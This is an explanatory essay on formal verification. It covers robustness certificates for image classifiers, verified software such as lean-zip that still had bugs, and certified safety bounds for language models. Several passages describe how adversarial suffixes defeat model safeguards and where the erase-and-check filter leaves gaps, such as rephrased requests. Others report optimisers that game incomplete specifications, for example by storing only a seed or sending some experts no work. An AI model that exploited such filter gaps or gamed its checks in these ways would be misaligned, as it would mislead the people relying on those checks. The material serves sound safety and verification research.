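The maximum norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel. With ε = 0.1, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The images within this distance of x form a norm ball around it. Balls can also be defined with other norms, such as the ℓ₀ norm, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changed, and the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

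Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property because it is defined by distances between inputs rather than by what the inputs mean. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks is domain-specific, so an aviation engineer can judge from reading it whether it is sensible. With local robustness, someone has to check separately whether people would give every image in the ball the same label as x.

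Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in a different class. If ε is smaller than ε*, the certificate requires the right class for every image in the ball of radius ε around x, but harmless changes outside the ball can still fool the classifier. For example, moving a digit one pixel to the side can turn black pixels white, which puts the new image at a distance of up to 1 from x, although anyone would read the same digit. If ε is larger than ε*, the ball contains an image that people would put in a different class, and a certified classifier must give it the same class as x.

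Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an error of each kind. Both definitions start from an image x that the classifier gets right and an altered image x* within ε of it:

- x* is a sensitivity example if the classifier changes its answer. The usual assumption is that people would not change theirs.
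- x* is an invariance example if the classifier keeps its answer but people now see a different class.

A certificate rules out sensitivity examples within its radius. But if the ball around a correctly classified image contains an image that people would label differently, the certified model gives both images the same label, so the second is an invariance example.

### Digits that people relabelled

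Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε up to 0.4. This limit allows large changes to an image, since white strokes can fade to a brightness of 0.6 while new strokes appear on the black background at 0.4.

The researchers used a program to alter 100 test images. For each one, the program took training images of other digits, then rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them slightly to line them up with the test image. It picked a close match and moved the test image's pixels towards it as far as ε allowed. An ℓ₀ version changed only a few groups of pixels, on average 26 of the 784 pixels in the successful cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

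Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. This step used no classifier, so the success rates measure only how people labelled the images.

| Permitted change | People relabelled, automatic | People relabelled, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |
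| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless labelling doesn't explain these figures, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

The researchers next ran the altered digits through a classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed that the classifier gave the right class and kept it under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images at that radius, the classifier gave the original digit's class 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of the hand-made images.

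These scores are almost exactly what a classifier that never changes its answer would get, since people had relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof correctly guaranteed a constant answer, and the classifier gave one. This failure would remain even with exact arithmetic, unlike the false certificates that rounding can produce.

The 50 images were designed to change what people see, so the 12% doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. It's still fair to judge a certificate on deliberately chosen images, because a certificate is meant to cover the worst case.

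Classifiers without this robustness agreed with people more often. Among the ε = 0.4 images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51%, and a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 agreed on 16%. For the ε = 0.3 images, the figures were 33% and 0%. The samples are small, but in a further series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training radius rose, and even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

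A classifier with this fault can still score well on normal test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an artificial task, simplified here to two numbers per image. The first number is +½ or −½, and its sign determines what people see. The second is +1 or −1. It has little to do with the class in general, but in a tidied dataset its sign matches the first number's 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number scores 99% on this dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first number by just over ½ can reverse what people see, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

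MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. The number of pixels brighter than ½ is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8, and changing a black or white pixel's brightness by 0.4 can't move it across that threshold.

### A distance that matches human judgement

Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a distance aligned with human judgement, the obvious remedy, is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people (Lemma 4). They call a distance aligned if, for every image x, all images of the same class as x are closer to x than any image of another class.

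An aligned distance for digits can be used to build a perfect classifier. The classifier stores ten labelled images, one of each digit, and gives a new image the label of the nearest one. If the new image shows a 3, alignment means that the stored 3 is closer than the other nine, so the label is right. A perfect classifier can also be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

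A specification that defined exactly when people would still see the same thing would already contain a solution to the task, so a developer could use it in place of the network.

The lemma uses a very demanding definition of alignment, so it doesn't rule out every useful specification. Under that definition, a thin, slanted 3 has to be closer to a thick, upright 3 than to any other digit. A certificate needs only a set of altered images that people would all label like x, such as a small enough ball, and that set may leave out most harmless changes. The lemma also compares the difficulty of two problems without establishing how hard either is. For example, if everyone agrees that grain is damp above a reading of 0.55, both the classifier and the distance are easy to write.

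### Smaller radii and photographs

The MNIST result is an extreme case because its radius, ε = 0.4, is close to 0.5. At ε = 0.5, a perturbation can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on images of two different classes. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers could train networks to be robust at large radii.

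Radii for photographs are much smaller. Ladner and colleagues' vision transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255, which changes each pixel value in an 8-bit image by at most one step. People would rarely relabel an image after such a change, so here the property is about as safe a proxy for human judgement as a norm ball can be. The property is also very weak, and the benchmark's two networks correctly classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images.

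The standard radius for attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is 8/255, or about 0.03. Even a change that small can alter the class an image appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust classifier at this radius and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. Based on those labels, the researchers judged 727 images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A classifier certified to give the original class on those images would disagree with most of the people.

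Three raters from the research team are weak evidence for an exact rate, and CIFAR-10 images are easy to misread because they are only 32 pixels wide. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a similar effect with larger photographs and larger changes. They altered photographs by up to 30 in the ℓ₂ norm, or about 8% of the brightness range per pixel value if the change is spread evenly, and showed each one for a fifth of a second. Changes designed with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, while changes designed with a robust network altered about 90% of them. But the robust network was trained with a radius of only 3, so the experiment doesn't show that balls of the usual radius contain images that change people's answers.

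A smaller radius is therefore a good answer to invariance examples, provided someone checks it against human judgement for the images in question. It does not help with harmless changes outside that radius, such as shifting a digit by one pixel.

### Proofs about fog, rotation and blur

Another reply is to specify the harmless changes directly. A semantic specification might cover every rotation of an image by up to ten degrees, or every brightness setting within a range. The set of images then has one dimension instead of hundreds or thousands, and it can include images far from the original in pixel distance.

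Developers can also train on such changes, which is called data augmentation. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they had rotated and shifted before adding the usual pixel changes. These networks agreed with people on invariance examples more often than robust networks without the augmentation did, but at large radii they still did worse than an ordinary network.

Fog and snow have no simple formula, so in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a generator to learn such changes from data. As in the runway work, they verify the generator and classifier as one network. The generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and outputs a version of x with, for example, more or less fog. The specification requires the classifier to give the right class to G's output for every z of size at most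 δ.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images the method could certify, with 20 minutes for each.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees or metres of visibility. Its scale depends on the generator and even on the image.

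Wu and colleagues also tested whether training against pixel changes helps with shear. At δ = 0.1, they could certify 62.4% of images for an ordinary network, 73.8% for one trained against pixel changes and 86.6% for one trained on generated shear. Training against pixel changes therefore helped, but less than training on generated shear.

As with the runway images, the guarantee depends on the generator. A theorem from earlier work shows that if training goes well enough, then with high probability the generator can come within a small distance β of each real altered image. But β is again a pixel distance, so a proof about real images would also have to cover a norm ball around each generated image.

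A failed proof is useful here because it produces a counterexample that a person can look at. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also points out, the image may reveal a fault in the classifier or a fault in the generator. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so a generator that never makes thick fog can go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues want people to review the generated changes for this reason. (Specifications that use a learned model of harm depend on that model in the same way.)

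The approach has grown slowly. In the 2026 verification competition, all 72 questions in the benchmark on real-world distribution shifts were still about sheared MNIST digits.

### Recent evidence on what users get

A norm ball around a photograph covers a tiny part of the images that people can recognise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust classifiers well outside such balls. These classifiers were trained to resist attacks at ε = 4/255 but had no robustness proofs. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers searched a generator's output for images that the two confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 of these images, and ten people chose between the two classes for each.

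On the images that targeted it, each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and each person's answer matches exactly one of them. Individual classifiers could still have scored well above or below that, but none did. According to the researchers' simulation, a classifier that matched human judgement would have scored about 86%.

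Seventeen other robust classifiers give a cleaner comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. There was no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more often. Reznik and colleagues stress that none of this is a failure of robustness as defined, because the definition does not cover images so far from the photographs.

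*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a more favourable link between robustness and human perception. Networks accept an enormous range of images as examples of a class, including some that look like noise to people. In more robust networks, this range has fewer dimensions, which the paper interprets as closer alignment with human perception. Both findings can be true, because a network may stop accepting noise as a lion and still misplace the boundary between lions and race cars.

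Certified accuracy may also fail to carry over to new, ordinary images. Each certificate is a proof about one image, and certified accuracy is the percentage of images in a particular test set that are classified correctly and have a certificate. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks whose training differed only in the random seed. Their certified robustness varied much more than their accuracy, and by more than most of the improvements reported for published methods. Networks with better than average results on one test set were not always better than average on a second.

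Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that when a deployed classifier receives an image without a correct label, a certificate shows only how far the image is from the nearest change of class. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may apply to the wrong answer. A classifier that gave every image the same class would receive a certificate for every image. Published figures for certified accuracy avoid this problem by counting only correct answers, but a user with a new image has no label to check the answer against.

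The choice of norm also matters to users. Under Cullen and colleagues' rule for converting certificates between norms, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees protection against an attacker who may change every pixel value only if each change is at most 0.009. Rotating an image can change it by more than either limit.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that words like "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which could leave them less secure than before. They call for research on how users understand certificates but present no data on it.

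## Verified software that still failed

People can often state the requirements for ordinary software in full. A compression program, for example, must be able to restore the original file. By contrast, nobody can write down exactly which images show a 3. Programmers can also prove far more about ordinary code than about a neural network, because they can write the code and the proof to fit each other. Most known failures of verified software come from parts of the system or the requirement that the proof left out, and rarely from a vague requirement or a weak verifier.

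### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

zlib is a C library that compresses data in a huge number of programs. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so one file can hold a program and a proof about it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

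Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude worked with little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. It first wrote a readable version of the program, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, is that for every byte sequence d of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level ℓ,

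decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok d

Here "ok d" means decompression succeeds and returns d. Testing could never establish this, since there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ inputs of just 100 bytes.

The size condition is a by-product of the proof. To show that a function always finishes, a programmer can give it a limited number of steps, called fuel. Claude chose an input size for which the fuel would not run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the condition. In the version Lean (2026) presented in June, the user instead sets a maximum output size, and the round-trip property holds for all data up to that size.

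A round-trip theorem can hold for a program that leaves the data unchanged. If compress(d, ℓ) = d and decompress(d) = ok d, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok d for data of any size. A program that reverses the bytes when compressing and reverses them back when decompressing also satisfies the theorem, although no other software could read its files.

A requirement that every compressed file be shorter than the original could not be met. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two originals would share a compressed version, and decompression would get at least one of them wrong. A workable size requirement would have to concern averages or particular kinds of data.

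Claude also proved round trips for raw DEFLATE, the compression method at the core of zlib, and for gzip, a related file format. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum. A round-trip proof alone doesn't show that other programs can read lean-zip's files, but the zlib tests give some evidence that they can.

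Eight years earlier, Senjak (2018) had gone further in this respect by formalising the DEFLATE standard itself in the proof assistant Coq, as well as proving a round trip. A program that leaves data unchanged fails this specification, because most files are not valid DEFLATE data. Senjak calls the formalisation "well-tested", and testing is the best available evidence that it matches the standard, since no proof can compare a formula with English prose. Even full conformity would not guarantee compression, because DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data, and zlib's level 0 uses only those.

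### What 105 million runs found

In April 2026, kirancodes had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to make it fail. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, and the agent also wrote 48 attack files based on known zlib vulnerabilities. The tests found two bugs, both outside the scope of the proofs.

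The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes. It computed this total as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the true total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, so the computed total was 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program then read data into them as if it had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. Data written past the end of the reserved area can overwrite other parts of memory, and attackers often exploit this to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug by declaring an enormous size in its header.

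This is a representation gap with a cause similar to that of rounding errors. The proof models arrays as mathematical objects, while the machine computes their sizes with a fixed number of digits. Every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works, and this bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The corrected code reports an out-of-memory error, and similar size calculations now stop the program if they overflow.

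The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser requested as much memory as the header declared without checking that number against the file's size, so a 156-byte file whose header declared several exabytes crashed the program. The standard unzip program makes this check and does not crash. Claude had proved no theorems about the parser, so this part of the program had no specification. Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have ruled out the crash and blocked this route to the runtime bug.

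The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled application code. kirancodes compares this result with tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler. In those tests, Yang and colleagues (2011) found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The lean-zip result is good evidence that the code is reliable, but weaker evidence that proving the theorem made it reliable. Lean prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas fuzzers mainly supply damaged or malicious ones.

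### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Researchers saw the same pattern years before AI systems wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems in which several computers share data, with proofs that they keep it consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None were in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and they were what the proofs covered.

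Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the clients. The proofs relied on false assumptions about this layer. Chapar's proof assumed that a network message never arrived twice, but one could, and the duplicate could make the data inconsistent. In Verdi, a crash while the system was saving a snapshot of its state could destroy data.

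The remaining five bugs were in specifications and verification tools. One tool could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed.

The false assumptions concerned only a small fraction of the unverified code, mostly at its interface with the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that concentrates its tests there and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs doesn't predict how many a mature verified product would have, but their location suggests where to look for others.

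### Bugs in the proof checker

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the running program. For lean-zip, it includes the compiler, the proof checker, and the runtime.

In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem but rely on a bug. Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review tool.

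Lean can evaluate a function by following its logical definition or by running its compiled code, which is faster. A command called native_decide accepts the compiled code's answer as a proof. The two methods disagreed for one string function. When the function was called to extract one byte at an extremely large position in a text, the logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the entire text. Together, these results "prove" that a non-empty text is empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

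Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement itself five days after the report. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and the list for this proof shows that it relies on native_decide. Users already knew that native_decide was a weak point, and cmlsharp, Wieser and colleagues (2025) had discussed an earlier bug in it.

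Avoiding native_decide protects a mathematician from this kind of bug, but it does not fully protect the user of verified software. If a program calls a function whose compiled code differs from its definition, a theorem about the program can be valid while the running program violates it.

Lean's kernel has had bugs too. On 22 July, its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use it to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Six days later, the developers fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even when proofs were checked with comparator (Lean, 2026).

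The usual defence is a second, independently written checker. One of these, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar found. Kumar still got a false proof past both checkers by combining the kernel bug with an unrelated bug in an older version of nanoda. According to a summary of the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, independent checking still works, since the attack needed a different bug in each checker, but users need current versions of both.

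An author is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but the risk is higher when the proof comes from an AI system that has searched for anything the checker will accept.

### What a proof about a library covers

de Moura writes that AI is making proof practical at scale, and wants verified versions of the libraries that most other software relies on, starting with cryptography. The attempt to prove a property is useful in itself, de Moura argues, because a wrong assumption shows up as a step that nobody can prove.

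The conclusions a user may draw still depend on the property proved. For example, a proof might show only that a library, running in a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Proving that a library has no memory errors on small inputs would be useful, because memory errors are a major source of security holes. Even a proof this limited can rule out serious attacks, since the file that triggered the bug in Lean's runtime had only 156 bytes. But the proof wouldn't cover a program that runs several threads or accepts larger inputs, and a library without memory errors can still return wrong answers.

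A proof that a program always returns the right answer doesn't cover how long the program takes. De Moura imagines an encryption library that passes every test but whose path through the code depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing it. Ruling this out requires a separate proof about timing.

The trusted base also varies between projects. SampCert, a program with proofs in Lean, generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in an Amazon data-analysis service. According to de Moura, a custom tool translates SampCert into the code that runs, so users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

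### How optimisation finds omissions

The bugs in the verified systems were accidents. An optimiser, by contrast, tries many candidate programs and keeps the best one that passes the checks, so it tends to select programs that ignore an unwritten requirement if ignoring it makes them faster.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a key-value store whose optimised program kept only a seed, a short piece of data from which it recomputed each of the benchmark's predictable values. They write that few people would think to require a store to keep the values that clients supply, and that they hadn't thought of it themselves.

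Unpredictable test values would have defeated this trick. A seed takes up the same small space however much data it replaces, but a store that might receive any of the 256ⁿ possible values of n bytes generally needs n bytes to record which one it got.

A proof covering every possible value would also have defeated the trick. Such a proof stops a program from exploiting untested inputs, but the program can still exploit a requirement missing from the theorem. de Moura's claim that a proof cannot be gamed, because it covers all inputs, is therefore too strong. An optimiser asked for the fastest program that satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem would choose one that leaves the data unchanged, because the theorem doesn't require compression.

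Another of Krentsel and colleagues' cases has this form. An optimiser had to balance the load among a language model's experts, the parts of the network that each handle a share of the work. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. More realistic test data would not have helped, because the stated objective did not require every expert to receive work.

The lean-zip project has a better safeguard for its own optimisation. In February 2026, Claude was developing a faster version together with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable version. The readable version is then the specification, so a program that leaves the data unchanged fails it. However, any mistakes in the readable version will also be in the faster one.

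### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two measures, soundness and completeness, which have different meanings here than they do for verifiers. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To estimate both, a tester collects inputs with known correct outputs and checks that the specification accepts them, then alters the outputs and counts how many the specification rejects. The tester must be able to tell which outputs are correct, which is easy for short lists of numbers but much harder for a requirement such as avoiding harm.

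In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], where the correct result is [2, 3], it works as follows:

| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
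|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's version accepts the empty list for any input because it doesn't require the shared elements to appear in the result. The corrected version adds that requirement. Across the evaluation, the automated measures revealed three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

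Testing with altered outputs, however, would not have exposed the loophole in lean-zip's theorem. Changing even one byte of the restored data makes the equation fail, so the theorem appears complete. To find the loophole, a tester has to try a deliberately wrong program, such as the one that leaves data unchanged, and see that it satisfies the theorem.

Another method is to ask users about examples. TiCoder generates several candidate programs from a user's request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For the common-elements task, it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" makes clear that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder increased the share of correct evaluations of AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark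 problems. The method also can't reveal an omission that all the candidates share, because it won't make their outputs differ.

Language models can also write specifications from a description of what the code should do. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, the conditions that models wrote for functions' outputs caught only one bug in eight. An established tool had missed some of the bugs they caught.

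A team can also formalise the same system a second time and compare the versions. De Moura gives the example of Rabia, a protocol that helps a group of computers agree. Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore was moving an existing verification of Rabia to its own tool, Veil, when it noticed a discrepancy that two other tools had missed. This is a single success, so it does not show how often the method works.

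Amazon uses a similar comparison to check code against its specification. Its access-control language, Cedar, has a model in Lean and a production version in Rust, and Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random tests every night. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but if both omit the same requirement, the tests won't reveal the omission. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that adding code reviewers may not expose an omission if they all work from the same written requirements.

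## What has been certified about language models

The theorem about lean-zip omitted compression, but a programmer could have added it. A similar omission is harder to fix for a language model, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. Researchers usually substitute an oracle, a program that labels each text as acceptable or not. It may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or another language model. Most certificates for language models are correct proofs about an oracle's labels for a limited set of prompts, so their value for safety depends on how well those labels match human judgement.

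### A filter that a short suffix cannot fool

Many operators screen requests with a safety filter, which labels a prompt as harmful or safe before the model answers it. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find nonsense strings that defeat a model's safeguards when added to a harmful request. A 20-token suffix could reduce the share of harmful prompts that GPT-3.5 handled correctly to 16%. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a filtering procedure with a proof.

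The procedure runs the filter on the original prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the prompt. Suppose the filter flags "Write a phishing email" and an attacker sends "Write a phishing email hilt thou ordinary". If each word is one token and d = 3, the filter checks four versions, the last of which is "Write a phishing email", so the procedure rejects the prompt.

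The general proof is just as short:

1. Let P be a prompt that the filter flags, and let α be any suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d.
2. The procedure removes every number of tokens from 1 to d from the end of P + α, so one version has exactly m tokens removed.
3. That version is P.
4. The filter flags P, so the procedure rejects P + α.

The argument works for any filter and any method of finding the suffix. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and 21 runs of the filter cover all of them.

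The assumption that the filter flags P rests on testing. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. These rates are also the "certified accuracy" of erase-and-check, since the proof guarantees that it flags every suffixed version of a prompt the filter flags. But they were measured on samples, and a perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 97% for prompts of the same kind.

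A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the results for safe prompts matter too. No proof covers those results, and each extra version of a prompt that is checked adds another chance of a false alarm. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt by checking every version of the prompt with up to a set number of tokens removed. A 20-token prompt has about 60,000 versions with up to six tokens removed, and with DistilBERT this check took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

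The certificate doesn't cover a rephrased request. If the attacker asks for "a message from the IT department that gets staff to confirm their passwords", deleting tokens can't turn this into the prompt that the filter flags. The filter has to recognise the new wording by itself, and its instructions may not help, because Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear. The procedure also doesn't check the model's answer, which can be harmful even when the prompt is harmless. The certificate would still be valid if the model behind the filter were replaced with a far more dangerous one.

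### Bounds on the probability of a harmful answer

Other certificates concern the model's answers. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the natural property to certify for a fixed prompt is a bound on the probability that the answer is harmful.

The simplest method is to sample answers and compute a confidence interval. If none of n independent answers is harmful, then with 95% confidence the probability of a harmful answer is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 answers that is 1.2%. For a bound of one in a million, a tester would need about 3.7 million answers without a harmful one. *C-SafeGen* (2026) also gives upper bounds that hold with high confidence, and uses a guardrail model to determine what counts as unsafe.

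With access to a model's token probabilities, anyone can calculate the exact probability of an answer, which sampling can only estimate, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because it omits only the harmful answers that the search has not found. To find them faster, the search follows a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harmful text. The bound remains valid if this direction is badly chosen, although it would be weaker.

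In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸. The oracle used to label answers as harmful was a list of three software names. One answer labelled harmful included a warning that such hacking is illegal and then listed Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic.

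A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is unsafe, but it cannot show that the model is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and it sorts finished answers into those that pass the oracle and those that fail. The probability of an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the answers that pass, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that fail.

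In their toy example, a model responds with a shell command when asked to list files. The oracle rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. After eight runs of the model, three acceptable commands have probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one destructive command has 0.09. The remaining 0.33 belongs to answers that the search has not resolved, each with a probability below 0.08, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search that extends one answer at a time could resolve every answer with a probability above 0.08 in fewer runs.

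The BEAVER evaluation covers five open-weight models, with 300 prompts per task. The paper's table counts a prompt as risky if the chance of a violation is proven to be above 10%, and as safe if it is proven to be at most 10%. Prompts with neither proof remain undecided.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
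| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The prompts included instructions designed to provoke violations, such as a request for swear words, so the numbers don't reflect ordinary use. Still, the model has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as any network in the 2026 verification competition. The method scales because it only runs the model and tracks the probabilities, without analyzing the weights.

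The amount of computation depends instead on the length of the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers in these tasks to 32 tokens, about two sentences, because the number of branches grows quickly with length. The label "safe" is also lenient, since it allows up to one answer in ten to violate the oracle. For toxicity, the oracle was a classifier called Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5, and a person might consider an answer toxic when Detoxify does not, or the reverse. The bounds hold for the model's unmodified probabilities, so a service with different sampling settings would need a new calculation.

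### A sample of prompts and all prompts

Each BEAVER bound applies to one prompt. For a broader result, Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of 50 openings of toxic sentences with 100 adversarial instructions to make 5,000 prompts, then drew the 300 test prompts at random from them. BEAVER labelled 54 of the 300 as risky for Qwen3-4B. With 95% confidence, it would label between 13.8% and 22.8% of the 5,000 prompts as risky.

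Only the lower figure is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided and some of those may also be risky. The evidence of safety comes from the 142 prompts that were proven safe, which by the same calculation imply that at least 41% of the population is safe by this standard.

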